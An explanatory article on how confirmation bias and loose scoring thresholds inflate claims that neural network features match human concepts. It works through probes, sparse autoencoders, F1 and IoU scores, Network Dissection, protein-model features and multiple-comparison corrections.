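# Confirmation bias in matching a neural network's learned features to human concepts

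## Features, concepts and the ways expectation enters

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Its developers design the training procedure, but they do not write the rules the finished network follows and usually do not know them. Interpretability researchers try to recover those rules from the numbers inside the network. They typically match some part of the network to a concept people already have. For example, they might match part of a protein model to the sites where a protein binds other molecules, or part of a language model to deception.

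Confirmation bias can make a network's feature seem to match a human concept more closely than it does. A researcher who expects to find a concept tends to look where it would appear, accept an approximate match, and describe the result in familiar words. This matters because developers would like to use these matches to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's goals. A monitor based on a wrong match would track something other than the behaviour it was built to detect.

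### Activations, features, probes and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A feature is any single quantity that someone calculates from the activations and proposes as a meaningful unit.

The simplest candidate is a neuron, one number in the list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a neuron that is strongly active wherever the text has the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things when someone changes its value. But many neurons are active on several apparently unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation is that the network represents each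 concept with a direction, a fixed mixture of neurons such as 0.6 of one plus 0.8 of another, instead of a neuron of its own. The network can then hold more concepts than it has neurons, as long as few of them are present at once.

One of the two main tools for finding directions is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen concept from activations. To build one for "blue", a researcher collects sentences, marks the tokens that refer to something blue, records the activations $h$ at every token, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is high on the marked tokens and low on the rest. She then tests the probe on sentences not used in the fitting. Because she has to choose the concept before she begins, probes find only concepts that somebody was already looking for, as Sharkey and colleagues point out.

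A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such choice. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$h \approx Dz = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, and $z_i$ is the strength with which that direction is present. The dictionary usually has several times as many entries as the layer has numbers, but for any one token nearly all the $z_i$ are zero. Each entry is a dictionary feature (papers also say "latent"). In the standard version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over a large body of text:

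$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \,(|z_1| + |z_2| + \dots + |z_m|)$$

The squared term is large when the sum reproduces the activations badly. The other term is large when the sum uses many entries or large strengths, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

A toy layer with two neurons shows the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and low total strength. Suppose the dictionary contains $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the activations for some token are $(3.1, 3.9)$. The sum $3.1\,d_1 + 3.9\,d_2$ reproduces them exactly, with a total strength of 7. The single term $5\,d_3$ gives $(3.0, 4.0)$, which is off by 0.1 on each neuron, with a strength of 5. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the loss is 0.70 for the exact sum and $0.02 + 0.50 = 0.52$ for the single term. Training therefore moves toward the single term, and the token counts as an instance of whatever $d_3$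 stands for.

This arithmetic doesn't include a description of what the feature represents, so somebody has to look at the texts in which $d_3$ is active and write one, called a label.

### Confirmation bias without bad faith

In the classic experiment on this kind of guesswork, described in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule. To discover the rule, they wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and after each set Wason told them whether it conformed. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it.

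The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it right at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced a rule. Those who were wrong had tried fewer than four sets on average, compared with eight for those who were right, and most of their sets fitted the guess they already had. One student tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, heard "yes" four times, and announced that each number was two more than the last. When Wason rejected this, she proposed that the middle number was the mean of the other two, then that neighbouring numbers differed by the same amount, then that one kept adding the same number. Wason thought some students had only reworded their rule but believed they had changed it.

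Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, gave the habit a more exact name, the positive test strategy. People test a guess by examining cases where they expect the property to occur, or cases where they know it has occurred. This cannot work in Wason's task, because every set that fits the student's guess ("increasing by two") also fits the true rule ("increasing"), so every positive test gets a "yes". Only a set that the student expects to fail, such as 2-4-7, can show that the guess is wrong.

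Researchers who study features can fall into the same trap. Suppose a feature is active on every colour word, but a researcher guesses that it represents "blue". She writes fifty sentences about blue things and the feature is active on all fifty, but she hasn't tested whether it is also active on words for other colours, such as red.

Positive tests can still reveal errors. If her guess had been too broad ("colour", for a feature that is active only on blue), they would have exposed the error at once, because the feature would have been inactive on her sentence about a green door. Klayman and Ha also showed that positive tests are usually the more efficient way to find errors when the property is rare and the guess covers about the right number of cases. Most features and concepts are rare. Suppose that blue things and the feature's activations each occur at one token in a hundred, and that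 half of the active tokens have nothing to do with blue. Checking active tokens would then reveal an error half the time, while checking inactive tokens for a missed blue would reveal one about once in two hundred checks.

Reading the texts on which a feature is active is sound practice. The simplest way to describe a feature, and a widely used one, is to read only the texts on which it is *most* active, but this can hide part of what the feature responds to. If blue produces the strongest activations and red produces moderate ones, the top twenty examples will all be blue.

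Confirmation bias doesn't require dishonesty. In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological literature, Nickerson (1998) distinguished it from the way a lawyer builds a case. He wrote that the term usually refers to "unwitting selectivity in the acquisition and use of evidence". People show this bias when they defend beliefs they cherish, but also when they test claims they have no stake in.

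Nickerson traced part of the error to a missing comparison. An observation $D$ supports a hypothesis $H$ only to the extent that the ratio $P(D \mid H) / P(D \mid \text{not } H)$ exceeds one, meaning that $D is likelier if $H$ is true than if it is false. People tend to consider the top of this fraction and forget the bottom. In the colour feature example, suppose "blue" and its rival "any colour" both give a 95% chance that the feature is active on a sentence about the sea. The ratio between the two hypotheses is then one, and remains one after fifty such sentences. But if "blue" gives a 2% chance of activity on a sentence about a red bus and "any colour" gives 95%, one active token there favours "any colour" by nearly fifty to one.

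### Where expectation gets in

Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretation into two approaches, and expectation can bias both. Some researchers start from concepts and look for the components that correspond to them, while others start from components and try to work out what each one does.

Researchers who start from concepts need a list of them. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, note that methods with a fixed set of concepts may miss novel representations the model has learned. If the list includes "blue" but not "colour word", a feature for colour words can only be labelled "blue" or left unmatched. Sparse autoencoders have no explicit list, but the choice of training text partly determines which concepts they find. Sharkey and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on general web-style text mostly lack a good feature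 for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts have one.

The researcher then has to decide how closely a feature and a concept must agree to count as a match. The tolerance is the amount of disagreement the researcher allows. Overlap scores measure the agreement, but researchers still choose the threshold. If something blue appears at half of the tokens where a feature is active, the feature matches "blue" at a threshold of 50% but not at 80%. The lower threshold is easier to accept when the researcher hoped to find "blue".

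Instead of choosing a label from a fixed list, many researchers now ask a language model to read the passages on which a feature is most active and describe what they have in common. The label can use any wording, but expectation still enters because whoever writes it has already seen the passages and has only human categories to describe them with. Sharkey and colleagues warn that interpreters may project their own understanding onto a model that is using unfamiliar concepts. A label is also easy to revise when an exception turns up. For example, "blue" can become "blue and related moods", and the new wording may look like a discovery, as it did to some of Wason's students.

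### Four claims about one feature

How much harm an expectation does depends on what the researcher then claims. For example, a researcher who labels a dictionary feature "blue" could be making any of four claims, each stronger than the last.

1. A probe can read off the activations whether the text refers to something blue.
2. This one feature responds selectively to blue.
3. The model uses this feature when it deals with blue things.
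4. Blue is the model's own category, and not merely the nearest human word for it.

Readability is the easiest to establish. A probe must succeed on new sentences and do better than it would on an untrained network. But information can be present in a system without affecting what the system does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw a parallel with neuroscience in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their task does not require.

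Selectivity also requires the information to be in one place. A probe may draw on hundreds of neurons, none of which has much to do with blue on its own. To show that a single feature is selective for blue, a researcher has to count both the tokens that activate it but have nothing to do with blue and the blue things that don't activate it. The examples that activate the feature most strongly give little evidence about the first count and none about the second. Even perfect selectivity wouldn't show that the feature is important, since Hu and colleagues cite work on artificial networks in which a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much the task depended on it.

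Testing whether the model uses a feature requires an intervention. The researcher changes the feature's value while the model runs, which is called steering, or sets it to zero, and checks whether the output changes as the label predicts. Hu and colleagues caution that such an experiment shows that the feature matters, but several accounts of what it does may fit the same result. If a feature labelled "blue" carries the information that a thing is blue, suppressing it should spoil the model's answer when someone asks whether a sapphire and a clear sky are the same colour. If it only pushes the model to write the word "blue", the model should still answer that yes-or-no question correctly. Other parts of the network can also compensate for the loss, so a weak effect does not prove that the model wasn't using the feature. The model may also represent blue elsewhere, even if the effect is strong.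 Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal, which researchers can turn up or down along a single direction without having shown that the model represents refusal only there.

The claim about the model's own category is the hardest to establish, and labels suggest it most readily. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and stress that it need not have a human name. A feature might cover blue, turquoise and melancholy but not navy, and the model might treat everything it covers alike. "Blue" would then be a fair translation of the feature but would misdescribe the model's category. A researcher has to look for cases where the human category and the feature differ, and see which one the model's behaviour follows. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) similarly calls for evidence that a feature plays the functional role of the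 human concept as well as occurring alongside it.

Networks sometimes solve problems differently from people. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small model that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might do such sums by carrying, but the model had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which breaks numbers into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. A flexible enough probe could probably still have decoded a "carry" from the model's activations, because they contained the numbers that determine it.

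Some philosophers doubt that the strongest claim has a single right answer. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a complex system has no one true decomposition, and that researchers should judge a way of dividing it up by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This is a good reason to be cautious about phrases like "the model's own category", but some labels are still better than others. If "blue, turquoise and melancholy" predicts what the model will do and "blue" does not, the longer label is better for almost any purpose.

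Researchers mostly inflate findings by showing evidence for a weaker claim and stating a stronger one. Sharkey and colleagues say that interpretability researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions, and the vocabulary makes this easy. Williams and colleagues observe that "feature" sometimes means a component of the model and sometimes a property of the input, so "the blue feature" can shift from meaning a direction in activation space to meaning blueness itself. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for structures that both predict a concept and causally affect how the model handles it, while many other researchers use it for any entry in a learned dictionary. A reader using the strict sense will take "we found a feature for blue" to mean that the model uses the feature, when the evidence may be a page of top-activating examples, which does not establish even that the feature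 responds selectively to blue.

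## How a match is scored, and what a loose threshold lets through

To check whether a feature matches a concept, researchers usually mark whether the feature is active and whether the concept is present at each token of a text or each pixel of an image. Activations vary in strength, so researchers first pick an activation threshold, above which the feature counts as active.

The usual overlap scores are calculated from three counts. True positives (TP) are places where the feature is active and the concept is present. False positives (FP) are places where the feature is active but the concept is absent, and false negatives (FN) are places where the concept is present but the feature is inactive.

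$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

Suppose a text has 80 tokens that refer to something blue, and a feature is active on 100 tokens, 60 of which are among those 80. Precision is 60/100 = 0.6, because 40 of the active tokens don't refer to anything blue. Recall is 60/80 = 0.75, because the feature misses 20 blue tokens. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.67. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the 60 tokens that are both active and blue by the 120 that are active, blue, or both, which gives 0.5.

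F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so perfect precision can't make up for very low recall. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$. F1 and IoU therefore always rank matches in the same order, but their values differ. An F1 of 0.5, for example, corresponds to an IoU of one third.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

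Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the weakness of precision and recall with an imaginary neuron that is active on pets. The test set has six images, and the neuron is active on the two dogs and the cat but not on the bear, the monkey or the flamingo. They treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity, so they swap the usual names of precision and recall. With the definitions above, four possible labels score as follows.

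| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Suppose a neuron activates on every image of a pet, including all dogs and cats, and on no other images. The label "animal" is too broad but has perfect precision, because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal. "Dog" and "cat" are too narrow but have perfect recall, because every image of a dog or cat activates the neuron. Only F1 and IoU give the top score to "pet" alone.

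According to Oikarinen and colleagues, perhaps the most common way to evaluate a label is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label fits them. This measures precision alone, so the label "animal" would get a perfect score even if the neuron responded only to dogs.

Two tests of the scores themselves build on this example. The missing-labels test starts with a neuron's correct concept and deletes a random half of its labels, which imitates a concept that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until the concept looks twice as common, which imitates a concept that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. The tests covered real neurons from image and language models and simulated neurons that matched their concepts perfectly. A score passed if it fell by more than a thousandth of its range for over 90% of neurons in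 every version of the tests.

Five of the 18 scores passed: F1, IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds. Precision never fell in the extra-labels test. In the missing-labels test, recall fell for only 46% of the real neurons and none of the simulated neurons.

Plain accuracy, the share of all places where feature and concept agree, failed both tests because most concepts are rare. Suppose a concept appears at one token in 1,000 and a feature matches it perfectly. Deleting half of the concept's labels makes the two disagree at one token in 2,000, which lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995 but lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5.

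Oikarinen and colleagues present these tests as a minimum requirement, and passing them doesn't settle how high a score must be to count as a match. If a feature fits its concept perfectly, either halving or doubling the concept's labels lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67, a clear drop but still above a threshold of 0.5. If a label covers everything that activates the feature but is $k$ times too broad, its F1 is $2/(1+k)$ and its IoU is $1/k$. A threshold of F1 > 0.5 therefore accepts labels up to three times too broad.

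### Rare features and balanced tests

Testing a rare feature also takes a lot of text. If a feature is active at one token in 10,000, a random sample of a million tokens contains only about 100 active ones. Researchers therefore often build a test set with equal numbers of active and inactive cases, and check how well the label separates the two.

Suppose a label classifies 90% of each group correctly. In a balanced set of 2,000 cases, it predicts activity for 900 of the 1,000 active cases and for 100 of the 1,000 inactive ones, so 90% of the predicted activations are real. Ten million tokens of ordinary text look very different. The feature is active at 1,000 of them, and the label correctly predicts 900. It is inactive at the other 9,999,000, and the label wrongly predicts activity at 10% of those, or 999,900. The share of predicted activations that are real is

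$$\frac{900}{900 + 999{,}900} \approx 0.0009,$$

which is fewer than 1 in 1,000. This share is the label's recall as defined above, because the label applies at about a million places and the feature is active at 900 of them. The label is more than a thousand times too broad, and the balanced test gave it 90%.

In principle, a researcher can correct for this by measuring the error rate on each group and weighting it by the group's true frequency. But the correction needs a very precise error rate for the inactive cases. Even if the label produces no false predictions on 1,000 inactive cases, the true rate of false predictions could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, if the label catches 90% of the real activations, only about 3% of the activations it predicts would be real.

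Some evaluations of automatically written labels use a milder version of the same shortcut, drawing half the sample from the strongest activations and half at random. When Oikarinen and colleagues tested this with 25 inputs of each kind, Pearson correlation detected the extra labels for only 60% of real neurons, although it had passed both of their tests on ordinary samples. They think this explains why an earlier study found low F1 scores for labels that had scored very well under such sampling.

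A good result on a balanced test shows that the label is related to the feature, but it gives very little evidence about how much the label covers beyond that feature.

### Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), one of the first large attempts to match features to concepts automatically, used a sound score with a very low threshold. It covered networks that classify images, in which each unit produces a map of activations, one for each region of the image. The researchers assembled images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each unit, they set the activation threshold so that the unit exceeded it at 0.5% of locations across the collection. They enlarged the unit's maps to the size of the images and computed the IoU between the regions above the threshold and the regions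 labelled with each concept. If the best IoU was above 0.04, they counted the unit as a detector for that concept.

If two regions have the same size and share a fraction $x$ of their area, their IoU is $x/(2-x)$, which reaches the 0.04 threshold when $x$ is about 0.077. A unit can therefore count as a "dog" detector when about 8% of its active area lies on dogs and it covers about 8% of the dog pixels. By the $1/k$ rule, labels up to 25 times too broad also pass.

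The 0.04 threshold is nevertheless well above chance. Two unrelated masks that each cover 0.5% of the pixels overlap, on average, at 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025 of them. Their union covers 0.009975, which gives an IoU of about 0.0025, a sixteenth of the threshold. Trying 1,197 concepts and keeping the best raises the score that chance alone can reach, but an IoU just above 0.04 is still decent evidence that the unit has some connection with dogs, though poor evidence that "dog" describes it well.

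The small active area partly justifies the low threshold. If sky covers 10% of the pixels, a unit whose whole active area lies in the sky has an IoU of at most 0.5%/10% = 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 would reject this unit despite its perfect precision.

The fixed area can also lead to the wrong label. Suppose a unit is active on 0.5% of all pixels, all of them blue, and blue covers 5% of all pixels. Its IoU with "blue" is 0.5/5 = 0.10. If sky covers 2.5% of all pixels and makes up 70% of the active area, the IoU with "sky" is 0.35/2.65 = 0.13, so the method labels the unit "sky". Something similar may have happened in one of the paper's examples, an early-layer unit that the method labelled "sky" and people labelled "blue".

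Bau and colleagues defend the threshold by saying that their qualitative results don't depend on it. A different threshold changes how many units count as detectors, but the networks stay in the same order. This is a good defence of their main use of the method, comparing networks and training methods. They also found that randomly rotating a layer's activations removed 80% of its distinct detectors, so the threshold doesn't let just anything through. But a stable order among networks doesn't show that the number of detectors in any one of them, or the label on any particular unit, is right.

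The order can also depend on whether one counts all detectors or only the distinct kinds of object they detect. Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* (2017), applied the same rule to two copies of one architecture. The copy trained to recognise objects had 858 object detectors covering 75 kinds of object, while the copy trained to recognise scenes had fewer detectors (774) but covered more kinds (84).

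To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images for each unit, with the most active patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. They compared labels only for units that people had found interpretable. In the last layer they tested, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the work, adds that the raters didn't know which labels came from the method. Since raters saw only the most active patches, this is another test of precision, and a label that was too broad could still pass.

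Many units scored well above the 0.04 threshold. The best detectors the paper shows have IoUs between about 0.06 and 0.29. Even at these scores, a label could be too narrow. One unit matched "dog" with an IoU of 0.152, nearly four times the threshold, but Bau and colleagues note that it was also active on horses. Another matched "airplane" at 0.144 and was active on both jets and white ellipsoids.

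### InterPLM and recall per domain

Research on protein models uses a much stricter threshold but calculates recall differently. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model treats each amino acid as a token. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of the protein language model ESM-2, with 10,240 dictionary features for each of its six layers. They compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators mark the known parts of proteins, such as binding sites and domains (stretches of the chain with a distinct structure or function).

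A feature counted as matching a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 on 25,000 proteins and again on another 25,000 held back for testing. Up to 2,548 features per layer passed, covering up to 143 concepts. At most 46 of the model's own neurons per layer passed, covering 15 concepts.

An F1 threshold of 0.5 is much stricter than an IoU threshold of 0.04, but it can still accept poor matches. A feature with perfect recall needs a precision of only a little over one third, so nearly two thirds of its active positions can lie outside the concept. A feature that is equally active on two unrelated concepts, and never misses either, has a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67 for each, so it would pass as a detector of both. Such features are plausible, since Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *ProtSAE* that single features in protein autoencoders often mix several concepts.

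Perfect recall is also easier to reach than it sounds if recall is counted by domain. One feature was active only at two particular positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which belong to enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It was active in all 45 of these domains in the test set. But Swiss-Prot labels the whole length of each domain, which is hundreds of amino acids, so the feature's recall counted by amino acid was 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02.

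Simon and Zou instead calculate recall per domain, but still calculate precision per amino acid. A domain counts as found if the feature is active on at least one of its amino acids. This raises the feature's recall from 0.011 to 1.0 and its F1 to 1.0.

The adjustment is reasonable. The feature is a perfect marker of this domain, and its ordinary score is very low only because the curators marked a long stretch and the feature picks out a small part of it. A biologist who wants to know whether a protein contains the domain would find the feature very useful.

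The adjusted score no longer shows how much of the domain a feature responds to. A feature active on two amino acids and one active across the entire domain can both score 1.0 and get the same label. If the curators had marked the whole protein instead of the domain, precision would not fall, because the marked region would contain at least as many of the active positions, and every protein with an active position would still count as found. Widening the marked regions can never lower the adjusted F1, so the score can't show that a label covers too much of the chain. It can still show that a label covers too many kinds of protein, because some domains would then contain no activity.

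Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, found similar hidden detail in the same small ESM-2 model, using their own autoencoders. Four features shared one database label, for a domain found in histidine kinases and some other proteins. One was active on the outer thirds of a region rich in helices, one on the middle third, one on the stretches connecting two such regions, and one on a helical region towards the end. The label was correct for all four, but a researcher who relied on it would miss these differences.

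A feature can also easily score high recall on long domains by chance. Setlur and colleagues report that a feature is typically active on about 1% of the amino acids in a protein. If that 1% were scattered at random, the feature would be active at least once in a domain of 300 amino acids with probability $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. Real activations cluster, so the true probability would be lower. But for long domains, most of the evidence for a match has to come from precision.

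The meaning of an F1 score therefore depends on what is being counted. Setlur and colleagues also tried predicting which proteins activate a feature, without predicting where in the protein. When they shuffled the data to remove any real relationship, the median F1 was still about 0.5. In that setting, a typical random match would score about as high as InterPLM's threshold.

### One receptor, three features

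In InterPLM, three features passed the F1 threshold for the label "TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel", a barrel-shaped structure in one family of receptors. Their scores were .998, .793 and .611. Simon and Zou looked at the proteins that activated each feature most strongly and found that only the .998 feature was specific to these receptors. The other two were active on beta barrels in general.

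If the feature with an F1 score of .611 had perfect recall, its precision would be about 0.44, and more than half of its active positions would lie outside the receptors it is named after. Simon and Zou report the difference and take it as evidence that the model represents both general and specific kinds of barrel. This reading is plausible, and more interesting than finding three copies of the same detector. But the headline count includes all three alike, as features that match a known concept.

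The strongest evidence that the matches aren't accidental is a control experiment. Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned, and repeated the procedure, including training new autoencoders. They found no features that matched the biological concepts in Swiss-Prot, but found hundreds strongly associated with individual amino acids. The amino acids are the model's input, so an autoencoder can recover them from a network that has learned nothing.

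The control shows that the threshold doesn't produce biological matches out of noise, but it can't confirm that each label is correct. The two general barrel features depend on what the model has learned, just as the specific one does, so a shuffled network would lack all three.

### Missing labels in the database

The best argument for a tolerant threshold is that the concept labels are incomplete. If a feature activates on a real binding site that no curator has marked, the activation counts as a false positive. Simon and Zou found one protein that strongly activated a feature for the Nudix box, a short pattern in certain enzymes. Swiss-Prot recorded no Nudix box in that protein, but another database, InterPro, did.

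Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary*, measured how large this effect can be. They trained probes to find helices, a common coiled shape, from the activations of Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. Scored by InterPLM's rule against Swiss-Prot, the helix probe had an F1 of 0.41. F1 rose to 0.85 when they scored probes on the same activations against labels from DSSP, a program that works out the shape at every amino acid from the protein's structure. By DSSP's labels, 90% of the apparent false positives for helices were helices.

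*RumiFold* (2026), a paper on a protein-folding language model, describes its label scores as lower bounds because a missing Swiss-Prot entry counts against a feature.

Incomplete labels are a good reason not to demand an F1 close to 1, but they also let a researcher who expects a match explain away any false positive as a gap in the database. Jedryszek and colleagues avoided this by checking the disputed cases against a separate source. When they did the same for strands, another common shape, only 61% of the apparent false positives turned out to be correct, and the rest remained errors.

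### Choosing the activation threshold afterwards

Researchers have since applied InterPLM's rule to larger models. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) used it to compare two sizes of ESM-2. The larger model had features matching 233 of 476 concepts, and the smaller one had features matching 72 or 95, depending on the type of autoencoder. As with Network Dissection, the comparison is more trustworthy than either count because both models were scored by the same rule.

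The original rule also allows flexibility in the activation threshold. Simon and Zou scaled each feature's activations to run from 0 to 1, tried thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and kept whichever gave the highest F1 for each pair of feature and concept. Varying the threshold makes sense because features differ in how their activation strengths are distributed. Oikarinen and colleagues also found it hard to choose one threshold that works for all neurons.

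But choosing a separate threshold for each concept lets one feature match several concepts that it would not all match under a single threshold. Suppose a text contains 100 blue words and 300 words for other colours, and a feature has a strength of 0.9 on the blue words, 0.3 on the others and zero elsewhere. With the threshold at 0.8, the feature is active only on the blue words, and its F1 for "blue" is 1.0. With the threshold at 0.15, it is active on all 400, and its F1 for "colour" is 1.0. Under either threshold alone, one label would score 1.0 and the other 0.4.

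Suppose a feature activates on colour words, and most strongly on blue ones. If the threshold is high enough to exclude the other colours, the feature can match "blue" with an F1 of 1.0, even though three quarters of the words that activate it are not blue. Held-out data protects against a threshold that worked by luck, but it would not reveal this problem, because the feature would behave the same way on new text. The remedy is to report the threshold along with the label, or to describe the feature accurately as "colour words, and blue ones most strongly".

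## Concept lists and the search for the best match

An overlap score compares one feature with one concept. Researchers often have thousands of features and hundreds of concepts, so they compute a score for every pair and label each feature with the concept that scores highest:

$$\text{label}(f) = \arg\max_{c \,\in\, \text{list}} \text{score}(f, c)$$

A closed list is one that the researcher fixes before examining the network and does not extend afterwards. For any feature, some entry on the list scores highest, so the formula always assigns a label from the list, even if that label fits poorly.

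Suppose a list contains only colours, and a feature is active on 100 words for gemstones. Thirty of them name blue stones, such as sapphires, and the text has 80 blue tokens in all. The feature's F1 score for "blue" is 60/180 = 0.33, and its IoU is 30/150 = 0.2. If no other colour scores higher, "blue" is the best match. It would pass Network Dissection's IoU threshold of 0.04 but not InterPLM's F1 threshold of 0.5, which would leave the feature unmatched. Changing the threshold could not produce the label "gemstone", because the list contains only colours.

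Adding concepts to the list can raise a feature's best score but never lower it. A longer list therefore tends to match more features, partly because it contains more of the right concepts and partly because each added concept is another chance for a match by luck.

### Four million comparisons

A dictionary of 10,000 features and a list of 433 concepts, roughly the sizes in InterPLM, make 4.33 million pairs. If no feature has anything to do with any concept, and an unrelated pair passes the test for a match only once in 1,000 times, about 4,330 pairs will still pass. When the pairs are independent, the count will almost always be within 200 of that figure. Real concepts overlap and real features resemble each other, so chance matches come in clusters, and the count varies much more around the same average.

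Chance matches can distort a headline result more than the count suggests. An unrelated feature has a $1 - 0.999^{433}$, or 35%, chance of matching at least one of the 433 concepts. An unrelated concept is compared with 10,000 features, so about ten match it on average, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 20,000. A researcher could truthfully report that her dictionary had a matching feature for practically every concept, even if every match were due to chance.

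The Bonferroni correction, one of two standard corrections for multiple comparisons, divides the acceptable risk of a false match by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false match below 5%, each feature-concept pair must pass a test that an unrelated pair would pass about once in 87 million times. The correction works however the pairs depend on each other, but it rejects many matches that are real but weak.

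The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the share of reported matches that are false. If 10,000 pairs pass the 1-in-1,000 test, chance could account for 4,330 of them, or 43%. The researcher tightens the test until that share is small enough. If 6,000 pairs still pass a 1-in-15,000 test, chance accounts for about 289 of them, just under 5%.

Another remedy is to choose the best match on one dataset and score it on another. Suppose a researcher measures how strongly a feature correlates with each of 433 concepts across 400 sentences. If all the true correlations are zero, each measured one will typically be off by about 0.05, and the best of the 433 will be about 0.15. On 400 new sentences, that best concept's correlation will drop to around zero, while a true correlation of 0.15 would stay near 0.15. Simon and Zou used their second set of proteins this way.

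The second dataset loses its value if the researcher keeps adjusting the method until the score on it improves. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, guarded against this by writing the predictions, thresholds and scoring rules into the analysis code. The researchers stored a timestamped record of that code before they trained any of the networks for the final test.

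All these methods remove matches that are pure noise, but they don't remove the gemstone feature's match with "blue", because that overlap is real and would recur in any new text.

### The best of 3,200 random directions

Researchers can also compare a feature with a known direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used this measure to test whether sparse autoencoders find features that the researchers had built into artificial data. They made each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions. They then trained autoencoders with 3,200 dictionary entries and recorded each true direction's cosine similarity with the closest entry.

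To interpret these scores, we need to know how close the closest entry would be if the dictionary were random. If we choose coordinates so that the true direction is the first axis, its cosine similarity with a random unit vector is that vector's first coordinate. The squares of the vector's 100 coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/100. The first coordinate has a mean of zero by symmetry, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, and it roughly follows a bell curve.

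Let $p$ be the chance that one random direction has a cosine similarity above $x$. The chance that all 3,200 fall below $x$ is $(1-p)^{3200}$, which equals one half when $p$ is about 0.00022. On a bell curve, that small a share lies more than 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, so

$$x \approx 3.5 \times 0.1 = 0.35.$$

An untrained dictionary will typically contain an entry with a cosine similarity of about 0.35 to any given direction. If a similarity of 0.35 counts as a match, the dictionary would appear to have recovered about half of the 3,200 true directions, and if 0.3 is enough, nearly all of them.

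Korznikov and colleagues counted a direction as recovered if an entry matched it with a score above 0.8, which a random entry would practically never reach. One widely used type of autoencoder recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions, although its reconstructions captured about two thirds of the variation in the activations. Another type recovered 99.9% in the same test, so the standard was achievable. When some directions were common and others rare, as in real networks, that type recovered 43% and the other types recovered 7–9%.

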